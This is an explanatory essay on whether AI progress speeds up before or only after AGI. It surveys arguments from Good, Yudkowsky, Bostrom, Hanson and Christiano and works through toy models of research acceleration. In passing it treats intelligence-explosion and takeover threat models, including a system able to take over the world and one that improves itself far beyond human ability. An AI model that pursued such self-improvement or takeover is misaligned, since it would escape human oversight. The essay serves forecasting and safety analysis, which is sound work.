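# Does AI progress speed up only after AGI, or before it? Sudden take-off scenarios and the case for earlier acceleration

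## Two pictures of when AI speeds up AI research

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do almost all the intellectual work people can do. In many forecasts, AI improves at roughly its usual pace until AGI exists. AGI then takes over AI research, and progress becomes many times faster. Critics reply that companies hand this research to AI piece by piece, so the speed-up starts before AGI and makes it arrive sooner. Which view is right affects when AGI arrives and what people would notice in the years before it.

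METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made this criticism in its May 2026 review of a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. It objected that the report's argument left out the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

### AGI, take-off and AI R&D

Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how it is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight definitions. Its own is AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level, and another is AI that automates all or nearly all of AI research. The paper also cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The automation of AI research matters most to the dispute over acceleration. It could come before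 AGI as the paper defines it, because a system might do everything an AI lab needs and still be bad at other work, such as law.

Take-off is classically defined as the period between AGI, or roughly human-level AI, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in every domain. Authors differ on when it starts and ends, and some start it years earlier, when AI can do a fifth of the economy's intellectual tasks. The same course of events can therefore count as a take-off of three years under one definition and a few months under another.

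AI research and development (AI R&D) is the research and engineering that produce better AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four stages: finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code and assembling the data), running them, and analysing the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, divides it by job. Research engineers write and debug code, monitor experiments and build datasets. Research scientists form hypotheses, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas should get computing power. At the time of the workshop, AI seemed to help most with the engineers' work, especially coding.

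### Faster researchers and faster progress

AI R&D has three main inputs. Labour is the thinking and coding, whether people or AI systems do it. Experiment compute is the computing power used to test research ideas, and training compute is used for the large training run that produces a finished model. AI can increase labour quickly, because a company can run many copies of a model at once, but this does not give the company more chips. A lab whose staff worked ten times faster would still have to run its experiments on the same chips. It would probably choose its experiments better, so extra labour can replace some experiment compute, though not all of it.

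It is hard to observe how much labour matters when compute stays fixed. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a lab with the same compute as today's but fewer researchers and much less working time. They argue that anyone who expects this lab to make much less algorithmic progress should also expect a large number of fast automated researchers to make much more. The inference is reasonable but loose, because labour beyond today's level could add little, so that a cut would slow progress more than an equal increase would speed it up.

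Because compute matters too, two numbers need keeping apart. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers or engineers work thanks to AI. The pace of progress is how fast AI capabilities improve, as a multiple of an earlier rate: at 2x, one year brings two years of former progress. Labour uplift is the larger number, and Greenblatt (2024), in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, gives a rough conversion. He assumes that two-fifths of AI progress comes from better software and that the other three-fifths, which extra research labour leaves unchanged, comes from elsewhere, chiefly more computing power. Write L for the labour uplift and b for the share of the software gain that a lab loses because compute holds it back. Then

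pace = 2/5 × [1 + (L − 1)(1 − b)] + 3/5

With L at 3 and b at 25%, the pace is 1.6x. It would be 1.8x with no loss and 1.4x with a loss of half. For a labour uplift of 10x, Greenblatt guesses a pace of about 3.2x, which implies a loss of nearly 40%; he expects compute to limit progress more as labour speeds up. He also mentions a cruder rule, in which the software speed-up is the square root of the labour uplift. That would cut his 1.6x to about 1.3x and his 3.2x to about 1.9x. These are guesses, as he says, but if they are roughly right, engineers could correctly report working three times faster while their company's progress sped up by as little as a third.

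We also need a way to measure the pace of progress. One option is effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so better algorithms count as more compute. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) uses it to define a "3X acceleration of progress" over a two-year period, but METR saw signs that some forecasters still understood the question differently. In Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, interviewers asked AI researchers a simpler question, how quickly ten years' worth of normal progress would go by, which avoids having to choose a unit for intelligence.

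### The link at which the pictures part

Most people on both sides expect very fast progress once AI can do all of the research. They differ about the years before. The AGI-first picture runs like this:

1. AI systems short of AGI can do parts of AI R&D.
2. People must still do the other parts, and those set the speed of the whole, so the pace stays close to what it was.
3. AGI therefore arrives roughly when the old trend says it will.
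4. AGI can do every part, in many copies and at high speed, so the pace leaps and take-off begins.

The gradual picture has the same first claim:

1. AI systems short of AGI can do parts of AI R&D.
2. Handing over those parts frees people for the rest, so the pace rises, and it rises further as each generation of AI takes on more.
3. Faster progress brings the next generation sooner, and AGI sooner than the old trend says.
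4. AGI completes a handover that is already well advanced, and the pace is high by then.

They part at the second link. Everything later in each chain follows from how much a half-automated lab gains.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives a first estimate. If AI does a share s of the work instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. Automating a sixth of the work gives 1.2x, half gives 2x, 90% gives 10x and 99% gives 100x. Most of the gain comes near full automation, which is why a sudden leap at that point can seem natural. But a lab that has automated half its work already has a labour uplift of 2x. Limited compute reduces the resulting speed-up without eliminating it. With a quarter of the gain lost, Greenblatt's formula gives a pace of 1.3x.

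Defenders of the AGI-first picture can answer that the law overstates the speedup from partial automation. People have to check the AI's work, and the tools fit badly into existing routines. Chan and colleagues list such frictions, along with compute, as things that could dampen acceleration. The tasks AI takes over first may also be ones that weren't slowing research down. Their opponents can answer that a half-automated lab does the same work faster and also runs experiments that nobody would otherwise have had time to write.

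### AGI ten years away, or four

Suppose AGI is ten years away at today's pace of progress. In the AGI-first picture, progress continues at that pace for ten years, then becomes ten times faster when AGI arrives.

In the gradual picture, let the multiplier rise exponentially with the distance covered, from 1 at the start to 10 at AGI. After x years' worth of progress it stands at 10^(x/10). Each small step takes its length divided by the multiplier, and adding up the steps gives

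(10 / ln 10) × (1 − 1/10) ≈ 3.9 years

The lab reaches a 2x pace after about 2.2 years, when it has completed only three of the ten years' worth of research. The remaining seven years' worth takes (10 / ln 10) × (1/2 − 1/10), or about 1.7 years. After AGI, research runs at 10x in both pictures.

| Years from now | AGI-first: pace | AGI-first: progress made | Gradual: pace | Gradual: progress made |
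|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1x | 1 year's worth | 1.3x | 1.1 years' worth |
| 2 | 1x | 2 | 1.9x | 2.7 |
| 3 | 1x | 3 | 3.2x | 5.1 |
| 3.9 | 1x | 3.9 | 10x | 10 (AGI) |
| 10 | 10x | 10 (AGI) | 10x | far past AGI |

For the first year, the two pictures are nearly indistinguishable. A forecaster in the gradual world who notices the change after two years and assumes the new pace of 1.9x will hold expects AGI in about four more years. It arrives in less than two because the pace keeps rising, so the forecast is wrong even if the forecaster measured the acceleration correctly.

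The result depends heavily on how the multiplier rises. If it climbs in a straight line from 1 to 10 over the same distance, AGI arrives after 2.6 years. If the whole exponential climb happens within the last tenth of the distance, AGI arrives after 9.4 years, and the gradual picture becomes almost the same as the one in which research speeds up only after AGI. The example also ignores diminishing returns, where each further improvement tends to require more research than the last, which would hold the multiplier down.

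The figure of 1.7 years therefore shouldn't be used to predict a date. The 2x mark, however, is also used outside the example. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic's safety policy counts a doubling of the pace as dramatic acceleration if AI is plausibly the cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites an estimate of about 2x from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

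### Jumps, early starts and feedback

Arguments about take-off often conflate three questions. Does one discovery take AI from well below human level to well above it? When does AI research start to speed up? And once AI does all of the research, does the acceleration cause further acceleration?

Answering one of these questions settles little about the others. The AGI-first half of the example contains no jump in capabilities, because AI passes through every level on the way up and only the speed changes. A jump can also happen when the speed-up starts early. If the decisive discovery is ten years of research away at today's pace, labs that speed up beforehand will reach it in less than ten years.

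The third question is whether progress keeps accelerating after the handover. In the example it does not, because the pace settles at 10x. Toner and colleagues describe two versions of the "productivity-multiplier model", both of which begin with AI automating a growing share of the work. In the "explosion" version, the boost over human-only research goes from perhaps 20% to 10x, then 100x, then 1,000x, as each improvement helps to produce the next. In the "fizzle" version, automation also proceeds, but the research yields too little relative to its inputs to sustain the compounding, and capabilities level off fairly early. Progress could also keep accelerating through better software alone, with the amount of hardware held fixed, which is called a software intelligence explosion.

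Their workshop also discussed an "expanding pie", in which people keep finding new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Progress may then be very rapid even though full automation never comes. This fits the early-acceleration picture rather than the AGI-first picture, in which progress speeds up only after full automation.

Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence can settle in advance whether AI progress will explode or plateau, since each side can explain why contrary observations will prove temporary. It is easier to test when acceleration begins, because that question concerns the years before AGI, and people inside a lab can at least try to measure how much AI speeds up research in a given year.

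### Why a "slow" take-off can bring AGI sooner

The older vocabulary makes much of this hard to see. "Slow take-off" came to mean a smooth one, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined it in terms of the world economy. In the version that *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes, world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. This definition doesn't imply that AGI will arrive late.

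In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, the forum writer Raemon argues that the term "slow" is confusing and prefers to call take-offs "smooth" or "sharp". In a smooth take-off, AI contributes to AI development throughout, whereas in a sharp one, people apply it seriously to that work only near the end. Raemon therefore weakly expects a smooth take-off to take less calendar time.

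The ten-year example supports this. Measured from when the pace first reaches 2x until ten years' worth of progress beyond AGI, the AGI-first take-off lasts one year and the gradual one lasts 2.7 years, though the gradual one reaches AGI six years earlier. People in the gradual world get some warning, because research visibly speeds up before AGI, but they have less time in total.

The comparison holds only if both worlds start the same distance from AGI, and forecasters seldom hold that distance fixed. Someone who expects bottlenecks to slow the take-off has reason to expect them to delay AGI too. In surveys, people who predict a slow take-off may well also predict a later date for AGI, even though partial automation by itself makes AGI arrive sooner.

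## 1965 to 2014: arguments that the acceleration follows the first human-level machine

The AGI-first picture is decades older than any measurement of how much AI helps AI research. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing, made the best-known argument for it in 1965. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, reworked the argument in blog posts in 2008 and a technical report in 2013, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed it as an equation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. All three wrote mainly about what happens once a machine can do AI research. They said little about the years before that, and some of what they said fits the gradual picture.

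### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
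3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step is plausible given the first two. If people managed to design the ultraintelligent machine, a much better designer should manage something better still. The fourth step requires each improved machine to design a better successor in turn. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) points out that Good left this repetition implicit. The fourth step also requires that the gains not shrink too quickly. Suppose the first redesign adds half of the original machine's ability, the next adds a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Ability then never reaches twice the starting level. If each redesign instead adds half of the machine's current ability, ten redesigns multiply it by about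 58.

The missing premise is that a given increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. The philosopher David Chalmers later called this the "proportionality thesis." Good didn't argue for it or say how long each redesign would take, and the speed of the explosion depends on that time as much as on the size of the gains.

Another difficulty is that his definition compares the machine with any one person, but whole research communities design machines. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Recursion, Magic*, a reader asked whether an AI would need to be smarter than one AI researcher or than all of them together. A machine could far surpass the best individual researcher and still contribute less than the rest of the field, at least until people ran many copies of it.

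Good offered something like a reason to expect human-level and ultraintelligent machines to arrive close together. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people could make human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that doubling the cost would produce an ultraintelligent one. Three years earlier, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) had made a similar comparison of costs. Raising a machine's latent intelligence from that of a small lizard to that of a baby would multiply the cost many times over, while going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add a small percentage. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical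 one.

On this view, nearly all the difficulty lies below the human level. Good gave no evidence for this guess, and he simply asserted that the explosion would happen.

In 1965 he wrote that until an ultraintelligent machine existed, people and machines working in close "symbiotic" partnership would perhaps achieve the best intellectual feats. The machine would supply speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and the person would supply imagination. He thought that by about 1980 the feats of such partnerships would attract large grants for further development. In this account, weak AI speeds up AI research by attracting money. In the 1962 essay he also expected work on AI to expand exponentially for about eight years, because programmers could now change a program in minutes instead of weeks. He added that even slightly intelligent machines would almost certainly transform scientific research.

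Good never asked whether this help would make the ultraintelligent machine arrive sooner. His predicted dates, 1978 in the earlier essay and probably before 2000 in the later one, were wrong. These errors are little evidence about the explosion, because the condition for starting it had not been met.

He had also stated less demanding versions of the condition. Good (1951), in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, thought that a machine would probably surpass human intellect once it could do its own programming. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, required only a machine good enough to design a better one. These versions are closer to the present dispute because a machine could meet them while remaining worse than people at many other tasks.

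### Yudkowsky's case for all or nothing

Yudkowsky's December 2008 post *Recursive Self-Improvement* argues for a sudden acceleration by considering what happens when a process that is good at improving other things begins to improve itself. According to a later summary, one should "either see it flatline, or FOOM", where "foom" is slang for an extremely fast rise in ability. On this view, progress at anything like the human pace would be very unlikely.

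In a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, another of the 2008 posts, he put the idea as a change of equation. Suppose a steady effort from outside improves a system along some curve, y = F(t). If the system's own ability now drives the improvement, the equation becomes

dy/dt = F(y)

A straight line, F(t) = t, turns into exponential growth. An exponential, F(t) = e^t, turns into a curve that starts at zero and becomes infinite at t = 1. Where F is flat or bounded, little happens. An optimizing compiler, which turns source code into efficient machine code, can make itself faster by compiling its own code, but the faster compiler produces the same output as before, so repeating the process brings no further gain.

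The equation by itself allows a middle ground. If F is a logarithm, F(y) = ln(1 + y), the rate of improvement is 0.7 when y is 1, 2.4 when y is 10 and 4.6 when y is 100, so progress accelerates gently over a wide range. In the same thread, Yudkowsky replied to the economist Robin Hanson that it was an open question which AIs would behave explosively.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, tried to supply the missing evidence, mainly from human evolution. Natural selection has no foresight and searches inefficiently, yet it kept improving the brains of human ancestors, and he saw no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before. Those brains did not help redesign themselves, so he argued that an AI that could use each improvement to find the next would improve much faster. He added that human minds look far from optimal, and that there is no known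 reason for mind design to become sharply harder just beyond the human level.

From this he derived a "bottleneck or breakthrough" dichotomy, in which a self-improving mind either stalls low on the curve or breaks through into an explosion. Minds between the two improve slowly and steadily, but this zone "need not be wide", and any mind inside it would be gradually moving towards the explosion.

Good had asserted that the acceleration would be sudden, and Yudkowsky gave an argument for it. His evidence is thin because it comes from a single lineage, is hard to quantify, as he conceded, and may not apply to engineers, who could find different steps difficult than evolution did. His argument also concerns a mind that improves itself "without outside help", whereas AI companies have thousands of researchers. A system that would stall on its own could still save those researchers a third of their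 time, and the people and AI together wouldn't stall.

### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky illustrated the threshold with the first human-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction, which took place in Chicago on 2 December 1942. In a pile of uranium and graphite, each neutron leads to an average of k new neutrons through the fissions it causes. Every chain of fissions dies out if k is below 1, while the number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is above 1.

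Enrico Fermi's team controlled k with a rod that absorbed neutrons. At first, each time they pulled it out a little, the neutron level rose and then settled. After the last pull, k was 1.0006, and the level doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The level doubled fourteen times, rising by a factor of about 16,000, even though k was only slightly above a value at which the level would have settled.

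The reaction was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerge late, from the breakdown of short-lived fission products. The prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, gave a k of only 0.9946 by themselves, too low to sustain a chain reaction. If they alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as it did. For an AI, an improvement that has to wait for a new chip factory is like a late neutron. Rewriting software or renting more computers takes far less time, and Yudkowsky expected an AI to be able to sustain its growth on these faster improvements alone.

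He used k to sort the views then current:

- **Fizzle (k below 1).** Most problems need exponentially more effort for each equal gain, so w units of work on self-improvement return only about log(w). If w is 1,000, the return is 6.908, and reinvesting it raises the figure to just 6.915.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI joins a world economy that already grows exponentially, and the growth rate rises by degrees.
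- **Explosion (k well above 1 on quick returns alone).** One system improves itself far beyond human ability before slower processes have time to matter.

The comparison makes earlier help from AI look negligible, because a chain that dies out seems to leave nothing behind. Yet a pile below the threshold multiplies whatever neutrons enter from outside. One incoming neutron leads to k more, those lead to k² more, and the total is

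1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

This is the same expression as in Amdahl's law, with k in place of the share of work AI has taken over. The total grows as k rises, so Fermi's neutron level settled higher after each pull of the rod.

In an AI company, human researchers are the outside supply. If each improvement, whether made by people or the AI, lets the AI find half of another on average (k = 0.5), the AI could not sustain progress alone but would still double the company's output of improvements. The pile analogy is therefore consistent with acceleration either before or after the threshold, depending on how k changes. If one discovery raises k from 0.1 to 1.1, AI adds only about 11% to output before that discovery. If k spends years rising through 0.5 and 0.9, research speeds up a great deal before k reaches 1.

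Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion might begin with a basic breakthrough, with an unprecedented amount of computing power, or among self-modifying programs that had already gone through "smaller cascades" of improvement. He wrote in a footnote that he was not arguing by analogy, so the case for suddenness has to rest on the evidence about minds.

### How low the threshold might be

Yudkowsky considered Good's starting point sufficient for an intelligence explosion but far higher than necessary. Natural selection produced human intelligence even though it can't write a computer science paper. An AI might therefore set off an explosion despite being worse than people at computer science, by making many more small improvements and using each one to search for the next.

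He proposed an upper limit of an AI equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann that explores computer science faster, and along more lines at once, than any earlier designers. If this AI couldn't build a better one, people couldn't either. His lower limit was improved versions of optimizing compilers and of genetic algorithms, which search for designs by imitating mutation and selection. His median guess lay between these limits. An AI in that range could be excellent at building AI but poor at, say, manipulating people.

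The label "AGI-first" therefore fits him only loosely. The intelligence explosion he described can start in a system that falls short of AGI, and he left open whether getting from there to superintelligence would take years or seconds. He does share the idea that there is a threshold and that little acceleration happens before it. In one class of scenarios that he took seriously, AI cannot usefully work on AI until it can do computer science about as well as people. Until then human scientists have to keep improving it, because it "is not capable of doing very much pushing on its own". This is the second link of the AGI-first chain, but he described it only as a possibility and did not estimate how much "very much" would be. He defended a sudden take-off again in 2021, against Paul Christiano.

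### Hanson's objection

The blog debate of late 2008 between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve itself very quickly. Hanson's view, roughly as Yudkowsky later summarised it under the heading of "combustion", begins with where growth comes from. Billions of people and firms invent things, trade them and reinvest the proceeds. No single contributor supplies more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science, and the arrival of human-equivalent AIs doesn't change that. For some time, then, an AI would owe most of its improvement to the rest of the world, and very little to itself. (Yudkowsky noted that Hanson had not confirmed the summary as fair.)

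Leads also stay small because those who have fallen behind can buy or copy what the leaders know. An AI that discovers a better algorithm may earn more by selling it to thousands of others than by keeping it, just as a novelist makes money by selling a book.

Acceleration then comes gradually. The first AIs are expensive and do a small part of the world's mental work. As they get cheaper, they do more of it, and the economy's growth rate climbs. Hanson still predicted fast growth eventually, with world output taking between a month and a year to double.

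Yudkowsky answered that whether one project pulls far ahead depends on whether improvements spread between projects. Human ancestors pulled ahead of chimpanzees because almost no genes passed between them, so chimpanzees could not acquire the genes for a better brain. AI projects might be in the same position, because their designs in 2013 differed so much that one project could rarely use another's improvements, and leading projects had reasons for secrecy. A project seven days ahead might then gain a lead that the others could not close.

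Yudkowsky's other answer was that large enough returns would outweigh the other factors. If a simple trick gave its finder superintelligence within five seconds, no rival would happen to discover it in that time, and the finder would have no reason to sell it. Yudkowsky found this case too extreme to be plausible and meant it only to show the direction of the effect. But the example assumes very large returns, which proponents of the "combustion" view deny, so it can't settle the disagreement.

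He also objected to Hanson's method. Hanson treated AI as the next in a series of growth modes that includes agriculture, whereas the inventor Ray Kurzweil compared it with Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips. Yudkowsky argued that when everyone finds a different comparison obvious, the new case is probably too unlike the old ones for any of the comparisons to work, and that a forecast as narrow as "a month to a year" is too precise. The criticism is fair, but his own appeal to human evolution also relies on a single case.

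He did, however, move "significantly" towards taking a distributed explosion seriously, because chess programs had improved faster once programmers began to share their code.

Much of the debate was about who would hold the lead, which is a separate question from when the acceleration starts. One secretive company could automate its research gradually over a decade, and an economy of AIs that freely trade improvements could speed up abruptly if they all became able to do research at about the same time.

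### Bostrom's ratio and the crossover

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reduces the speed of a take-off to a ratio:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. It is the sum of contributions from the system's builders, the rest of the world and the system itself. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort, so when it is high, a lot of work brings little improvement.

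Bostrom's take-off begins at the classic starting point, roughly human-level AI. The crossover is the point beyond which the system's own work supplies most of the optimization power. Its place on the scale of intelligence isn't fixed, because it depends on how hard everyone else is working. At the crossover the AI contributes as much as everyone else combined, so if human effort and recalcitrance haven't changed, improvement runs at exactly twice the speed that people would manage alone. In this simple accounting, the crossover coincides with the 2x mark that Anthropic's policy treats as dramatic acceleration, and some of the speed-up must come before it.

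A small case shows how much. Let people working alone raise a system's level, I, from 0 to 1 in ten years, and let the system add effort of its own equal to Iⁿ, measured in units of the human effort. With constant recalcitrance,

dI/dt = (1 + Iⁿ) / 10

The crossover comes at I = 1 for any exponent n. With a larger n, the AI's help stays small for longer and then rises more steeply.

| n | AI's help at I = 0.5, relative to human effort | Years to crossover | Further years to ten times the crossover level |
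|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 6.9 | 17.0 |
| 2 | 25% | 7.9 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 6% | 8.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.4 | 0.8 |

With an n of 1, early help brings the crossover forward by three years, and the rise afterwards is gradual. With an n of 10, almost nothing happens for nine years, and then the system's level rises tenfold in under ten months, much as in the AGI-first picture. Bostrom's ratio is a way to frame the question, but it is compatible with every row, so the answer depends on what one believes about its two terms.

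Bostrom made arguments about both terms and concluded that a take-off would probably be explosive. He expected optimization power to rise, at first because people would put more effort into a promising system, and later because the system would add its own effort. Recalcitrance might be low near the human level for several reasons. There could be a hardware overhang (enough computers already exist to run the new software at high speed or in many copies), and the system might quickly absorb a vast store of written knowledge. If recalcitrance fell to a tenth at the crossover, each figure in the last column would also fall to a tenth, and even the 17 years would become 1.7.

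Bostrom also raised the possibility that researchers lack one key insight for a long time, and that when they find it, AI might jump from below human level to far above it. Earlier systems would have contributed little, because they all lacked that insight. This would justify a very steep curve, but only if such an insight exists and is the last thing missing.

Recent versions of the argument depend less on a single threshold. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a feedback loop that begins with partial automation, as in the upper rows of the table. But their main evidence on whether the feedback would overcome diminishing returns concerns the period after full automation.

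## 2018 to 2021: the objection that weaker systems come first

Bostrom's ratio leaves open whether AI would help with research a lot or hardly at all before it reaches human level. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gave a general reason to expect it to help a lot. People can usually build a slightly worse version of a technology before the technology itself, and a slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would still have enormous effects. AI that speeds up AI development a little should therefore come first, followed by AI that speeds it up significantly, and then by AI that speeds it up radically.

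The objection works only if the weaker system arrives well before the stronger one and has a good share of its effect. Christiano thought AI that could grow the economy by half in a year would probably come years before AI that could double it in a year. He thought the historical record mostly supported this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

### A test based on world output

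Christiano defined a slow take-off as one in which world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. The definition was meant to make the disagreement testable. A four-year doubling requires steady growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling requires 100%. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling (9% a year) before a two-year one (41%). On the view he opposed, growth would go from 3% to 3,000% a year with no period of growth around 30% in between. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* puts Christiano's odds of a fast take-off at about one in three.

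*Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, reports that the economy has apparently failed a general version of this test twice, by doubling in n years without an earlier doubling in 4n years or less. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, but had never before doubled within 4,000 years. The economy probably also failed the test between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of farming, though estimates for that period are sparse. It passed during the Industrial Revolution. A fast take-off would therefore be the first failure in about 5,000 years. This is weak evidence against one, because AI that can do intellectual work may be as large a change as farming was.

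### Why AI might be an exception

Much of *Takeoff speeds* deals with reasons to expect a jump anyway:

- Human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Christiano replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could make them much better at it. AI developers aim directly at usefulness and would not leave such a cheap improvement lying around.
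- AGI might depend on one missing insight. He thought this uncommon in the history of technology, and saw little sign of it in earlier uses of AI.
- There might be a threshold of "universality", above which a system can learn anything given enough time. If universality is that valuable, he argued, developers will sacrifice cost and speed to get it early, and the first universal systems will be weak.
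- Understanding might "click" all at once, because every part of the world is connected to the rest. He did not see why it should.
- Powerful AI could spread through the economy much faster than today's AI does. He expected AI of intermediate power to take an intermediate time.
- A company might scale up a training run and get something far stronger than anything before it. But if a system that could take over the world is worth $X, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth someone's while to spend half as much on one that could transform it.
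- AI might begin to improve itself. AI that is mediocre at this should come before AI that is great at it.
- Progress might leap when people drop out of the process altogether. Christiano answered that by then people would be making modest improvements to the output and would no longer be holding it back.

The last item is the second link of the AGI-first chain. Christiano's answer to it assumed that AI could already do the work left to people, though somewhat worse. A lab would then keep its people only while they improved the result, and it would lose little by letting them go. This answer seems to conflict with Amdahl's law, under which most of the gain comes near full automation, but the law applies only when people alone can do the remaining work.

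The AGI-first view therefore requires a task that is essential to research and that AI can't do even badly until AGI arrives. One candidate is deciding which ideas deserve computing power. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* doubts that such tasks block everything else. It argues that interns in some labs do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for certain problems, so it must be possible to do two-thirds of research without being able to do all of it.

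### How often technologies jump

Christiano's appeal to history can be checked against AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), which looked for technologies that had advanced abruptly. The researchers collected suspected cases, chose a measure for each, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and extrapolated the earlier trend. They measured a jump by how many years early the progress came. For example, if a measure has been rising by 2 a year and a new development takes it from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate. The jump is therefore 95 years.

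They examined 38 trends. Twenty contained a jump of more than ten years, and 15 contained one of more than a hundred. Many of the trends were too irregular to extrapolate with confidence, so the researchers counted separately the jumps that clearly broke from the past. Only ten events produced a clear jump of more than a century, and these affected 12 of the 38 trends. Chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped to start the deep learning boom, didn't show one either, though the researchers had only two earlier years of competition results for comparison.

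Because AI Impacts picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, 12 in 38 is a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate check of 50 technologies, found big jumps in 12. The post's rough guess is that about four of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard. According to the post, even that rate, 8%, may be too high.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) also explains how steady progress in one quantity can cause a jump in another. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909, so if it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend for ships. But crossing required a range of about 1,600 miles, and planes got faster while engineers worked towards that range. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919,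 was about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

Grace adds that people could have predicted that intercontinental missiles would bring a similar jump. An unpowered missile has to travel at a certain speed to cover the distance, so anyone tracking rocket speeds as they rose could have worked out how large the jump would be.

AI could cross a threshold of this kind. But an AI that can write half the code for an experiment still helps the person who writes the rest, whereas a plane with half the necessary range was useless for crossing the Atlantic.

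Whether progress looks sudden also depends on the trend used for comparison. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve whose growth rate kept rising. If AI research is already accelerating, a forecaster who extrapolates a constant growth rate will mistake continued acceleration for sudden jumps.

### Yudkowsky's replies

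In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through Christiano's post section by section, and the two then argued in a live chat. They agreed that weaker systems come first, but Yudkowsky denied that these systems must matter much. He argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology often has less than 10% of the impact. He said that no cryptocurrency launched a year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also said that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, broke the trend in playing strength with few new techniques, and that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not planes that flew 80% slower.

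AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* treats that kind of example separately. It notes that anything that starts at zero has to leave zero at some point, and that this happens far more often than a jump in a trend already under way. By 2021 AI was already of some use to programmers, so its help with research was arguably above zero.

Christiano also suggested that AlphaGo leapt ahead because a large lab had taken over from individual programmers in a field where nobody had yet made the easy improvements. He expected companies to invest trillions of dollars in AI before AGI, leaving few such improvements to find. Yudkowsky replied that the money might go to the wrong approaches. One group could build the decisive prototype using an approach that others had neglected, spending $1 billion on it before anyone else had spent $100 million. Christiano granted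 that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

Yudkowsky accepted that AI's progress curve would look different from evolution's, because developers are aiming for generality. But he thought human evolution still showed that a small change in design can open up a vast range of abilities. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* notes that the step from chimpanzee to human took about 7 million of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared, and that the same share of AI's history since 1955 is about one year. The essay concludes, reasonably, that the analogy deserves little weight, because evolution was not optimizing for engineering ability.

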